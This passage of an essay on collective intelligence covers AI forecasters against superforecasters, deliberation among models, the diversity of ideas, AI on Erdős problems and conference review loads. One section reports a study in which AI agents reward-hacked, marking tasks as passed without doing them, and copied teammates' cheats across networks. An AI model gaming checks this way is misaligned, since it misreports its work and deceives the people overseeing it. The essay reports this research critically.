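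None of the large civic uses had a comparison group, so nobody can say what the public added. A county could test this at very little cost. Before opening a consultation, it would ask its planners to write a sealed list of the 50 projects they would recommend. Afterwards, randomly chosen residents would rate those projects mixed with the consultation's top 50, without knowing which list each came from. The overlap between the lists would show how many of the public's top ideas the planners already had, and the ratings would show whether the ones they had missed were any good.

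## Adding AI models to the crowd

AI models can now do many of the jobs that organisers used to give to volunteers. In the Habermas Machine they relayed opinions between people, but they can also contribute directly by forecasting events, proposing products and proving theorems. An extra model costs much less than an extra person, so an organiser might want to add hundreds. Forecasting is a good way to test whether this would help, because forecasts can later be checked against what happened.

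### AI against skilled forecasters

ForecastBench is a continuing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from published statistics, such as share prices, and others from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse the reasoning. It also ranked above the median superforecaster on the platform questions, which often concern one-off events.

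The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

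The platform questions also pose a problem, because the AI systems see the current market price and can do well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, looked at the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. At least 442 of them scored worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The Cassi system and the median superforecaster came closest. Most of these systems would therefore add little for a community that already has a market price, though they might help a lot with questions that no market covers.

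Live contests avoid the frozen baseline because people and AI systems compete at the same time. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer cup. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares these contests to exhibition matches.

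Metaculus runs a stricter test called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots answer the same questions. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in summer 2026 by only 0.26 points per question, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

*100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)*

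The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability that the bots would have assigned to the actual outcome if the professionals had assigned it 60%.

| Round | Bot team's score | Bots' forecast when professionals give 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
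| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The two teams may still have differed, since the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. A year earlier, the bots had clearly been worse. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The two teams worked under different conditions. In FutureEval's spring round, professionals had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, while each bot had 90 minutes and saw neither. The professionals may also have had help from AI, since de Neufville says that top forecasters already use it for research.

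AI forecasters are weaker on some of the questions an organiser would most like to ask. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect crime if a city adopted it. A community choosing between two plans needs this kind of forecast. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems had improved since the test but still trailed the best superforecasters. AI forecasters are also weak on questions about progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in November.

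### Choosing which models to add

Pooling more bots made the team much worse in Metaculus's summer round. The best ten bots together scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 together scored −12.08. In the terms of the table, the larger team would have given a probability of 53.2% where the smaller one gave 59.8%.

Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, so a mediocre majority can worsen a team's forecast. Many of the bots also resemble one another. In the spring round, more than 60 of the 173 bots belonged to Metaculus and used the same prompt with different language models. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) compared teams of different sizes for that round. The top bot scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 members.

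Wilson ranked the bots on questions that the professionals had not received, then tested the top ten on questions that both groups had answered. If he had used the same questions for both steps, some bots would have got onto the team through luck, and that luck would have counted again in the result. An organiser can use the same two-step method to pick human forecasters.

A weak newcomer can still improve a team if its mistakes are different enough. Suppose an existing forecast has a typical error of *s* and a newcomer's error is *k* times as large. The correlation between their errors is *r*, and neither is biased. The average of the two has an error variance of *s*² × (1 + *k*² + 2*rk*) ÷ 4. That is smaller than *s*², the variance of the existing forecast alone, whenever

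*k² + 2rk < 3*

| Correlation between errors | Largest error at which the newcomer still helps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the existing error |
| 0.5 | 1.30 times |
| 0.9 | 1.05 times |

To be worth adding, a newcomer that makes nearly the same mistakes as the team has to be nearly as good as the team, but one that makes unrelated mistakes can be a good deal worse. Giving the newcomer less than half the weight would let it be worse in either case.

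*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on questions from busy prediction markets, its AI system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. The system must have used evidence or reasoning that the price didn't fully reflect. A model that copied the price couldn't have helped, so an organiser who plans to combine a model with a market should keep the model from seeing the price during its research.

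### Discussion among models

Unlike the bots, the professionals could communicate with each other, so an obvious next step is to let the bots do the same. Schneider and Schramm (2025) tried this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The questions had all resolved before the test, but the models' training data ended before Metaculus published them.

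Each group had three members, either three different models or three copies of the same one. Each member first made a forecast alone and gave its reasons. It then saw all three forecasts and reasons, criticised them and revised its own. Schneider and Schramm took the group's median before and after this exchange. They also extracted three pieces of background for each question from comments on Metaculus. In some groups every member received all three, and in others each member received a different one.

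They measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.69.

| Group | Background | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
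| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion among different models with the same background information reduced log loss by 0.020, or about 4%, which is like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. When the background information was divided among different models, they improved by a similar amount, but their results varied too much to rule out chance. Copies of one model got slightly worse, though not significantly.

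Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without adjusting for their number. None of the results meets the p-value threshold of 0.0125 that a strict correction would require, so the 4% result needs to be replicated. Copies of the same model also answered twice and didn't improve, so a second attempt is unlikely to explain the gain among different models. More likely, copies learn little from each other's reasons because they share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

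The experiment can't show whether models pool facts better than the students who chose among candidates for president. The background information didn't significantly improve even the first forecasts, so the models may have had no useful facts to pool.

Mixing models may have helped more than discussion did. With shared background, the mixed groups scored 0.501 before discussion and the groups of copies scored 0.525, a gap slightly larger than the later gain from discussion. Schneider and Schramm didn't test that gap for significance. Still, three different models cost about as much to run as three copies of one model, so an organiser has little reason to use copies. The organiser can try discussion on old questions before deciding whether to use it.

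### When agents copy each other's cheating

AI models that work together can adopt each other's behaviour as well as each other's arguments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could cheat by passing the check on a task without really doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

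Copying a cheat is a form of herding, but it does more damage than choosing a song because it is popular. Copied votes are still real votes, whereas agents that copy a cheat may send the organiser hundreds of tasks marked as finished that none of them has done. If the organiser then treated agreement among the agents as a sign of quality, they would be counting the same cheat many times.

Vaid found that seeing the cheat rejected protected agents hardly any better than seeing it accepted. So it isn't enough to strike out bad entries after they're posted, as a moderator on a human forum might. It would be safer to check each piece of work before other agents see it, with a test as hard to fool as the Lean checks in the Equational Theories Project.

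Agents can also give one member a lot of influence for no good reason. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 copies of one model that spent three hours in the computer game Minecraft, where they were told to build a thriving civilisation. One agent, Ada, was listed first in the directory and became the leader, and others wrote to her for approval. The agents cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. They then spent their time in crowded shelters, rationing scarce food with a ledger, written rules and permits. They sent about 5,900 messages, or nearly 40 per agent per hour.

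That was one run, and nobody ran 50 agents without messages for comparison, so the result can't show whether talking helped or hurt. But it is easy to check whether a leader was chosen by alphabetical or directory order. An organiser can shuffle the list between runs and see whether the leader changes.

### Better ideas that look alike

Similarity among models is also a problem when a community wants new ideas. Early evidence suggested that AI would raise the average quality of ideas but reduce their variety.

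For *The Crowdless Future?* (2024), Boussioux, Lane and colleagues ran an open contest for business ideas that would reuse materials and cut waste. It attracted 125 people from around the world. The researchers also produced entries by guiding a language model with carefully written prompts, and 300 outside judges then rated entries from the combined pool of 234. The AI-assisted entries scored higher on financial value, environmental value and overall quality. The human entries were more novel on average, and the most novel human entries also scored higher on novelty than the most novel AI-assisted ones.

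Which entries are better therefore depends on what the organiser wants. A city that needs a workable recycling scheme would have preferred the AI-assisted entries, while a firm looking for something its rivals had missed might have done better with the crowd. The AI-assisted entries did better when the researchers told the model to make each new idea different from its earlier ones than when it produced each idea independently.

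*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly 300 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some could ask an AI model for one starting idea, some for up to five, and the rest had no help. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful (suitable for publication, for example) than the unaided ones. Less creative writers gained the most. Although each writer had a good reason to use the model, the stories written with AI help were more like one another.

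The same effect can be starker with product ideas. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people worked with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. Nine people who used ChatGPT, working separately, gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", so an organiser would have received roughly one idea from the nine of them.

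Using models from several companies doesn't necessarily restore variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models. Most of the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schneider and Schramm got more accurate forecasts by using different models, but that doesn't mean different models will supply different ideas.

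Prompting works better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The researchers attribute the original sameness to the usual training, in which raters tend to prefer familiar answers and the model learns to give them.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia distinguished fixation, where one person stays close to their own earlier ideas, from a lack of variety across people, and tested a remedy for each in an AI model. Asking the model to reason in steps reduced its fixation on its earlier ideas. Telling it to answer as various ordinary people, such as a birdwatcher, brought in different knowledge and worked better than asking it to imitate famous inventors. With both remedies combined, the model produced more diverse ideas than people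 did.

The sameness described in early warnings therefore comes from how people normally use these models, and is not a fixed limit. It is still a problem in an open contest, where the organiser doesn't control the contributors' prompts. Greater variety also doesn't guarantee a better winner, since a model can add variety by adding bad ideas. An organiser can collect people's own ideas first, generate a varied batch with AI separately, and have judges rate the two together without knowing which is which. The organiser should then compare the best few ideas from each batch, taking into account the hours people spent.

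### AI among the open problems

Mathematical communities have gone furthest in letting AI take part, partly because software can check the results. Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems has become the main public testing ground. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the site listed 1,217 problems in August 2026, 652 of them unsolved. The number of solved problems had risen by 145 since October 2025, though some of the newly listed ones may already have had solutions, and AI didn't solve all the others.

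Some of these results matter much more than others. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only a simple change to a well-known technique. But they call a few a watershed. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers about the conjecture.

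As with the Polymath projects, a list of successes doesn't show the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom take that point from Terence Tao, who also complained that announcements often omit the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the answer had already been published. In one study they cite that did report its failures, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection, and it settled nine, or about 2.5%.

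For a controlled test, Bloom chose the open problems that seemed most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 statements to prove or disprove. Five AI models each got one attempt per statement, without human help or internet access, and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A submission counted only if it contained a complete Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two of the 68 statements (3%), and the other four models succeeded on none.

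Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. This is compatible with the models' low score, because the test measures a single attempt costing at most $300, and work outside the test has no such limit. The test may also underrate the models' mathematics, since a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it out in Lean. A community planning its work can use the low score to judge what to expect from a cheap attempt, but the 17 solutions are a better guide to which problems will still be open next year.

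People did much of the work that came before the proofs. Bloom decided which problems mattered, and when a problem was ambiguous, he picked the version closest to its spirit. Contributors to an open library had already translated 48 of the problems into Lean. Software translated the other 17, and Bloom checked each translation. A few problems became more than one statement. Translations need care because the result can depend on how a term is defined. In the study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, one problem involved the "density" of a set, but its wording didn't specify which kind. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remained open.

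People also have to work out what a proof has added. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. In Polymath1, the participants understood the proof because they had built it comment by comment. A community that receives a finished proof from a model has to work to understand it afterwards, and it may be that no one feels responsible for that.

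### More answers than people can judge

The work of judging proofs grows quickly where Lean can't check them. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research and accepts proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and the organisers needed 30 expert referees for the 39 submissions. Each submission had two or three referees, which makes between 78 and 117 reports. Every new system would require a new set of reports. The referees could assess novelty and clarity, which Lean can't, but cheaper models don't reduce the expert time needed for each report.

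Conferences face the same problem with submissions from people who use AI. Recent editions of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee introduced experimental rules under which authors may submit at most five papers, submissions appear publicly under their authors' names, and an author must explain each one in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

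The count alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase or show how many of the papers are good. But the rules fit the problem. The limit of five reduces what reviewers have to read, and the video takes little effort for an author who understands the paper and a lot for one who doesn't. An idea contest could borrow both rules. It could also ask contributors to name the one entry they think is best, so that people who know the entries do some of the first round of judging instead of the organiser.

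Employers may also have to change how they judge people. In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow (2026) discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Committees that count papers would reward whoever generates the most. Online communities that rank members by the number of posts or accepted entries have the same weakness, and usually have fewer people to read the work.
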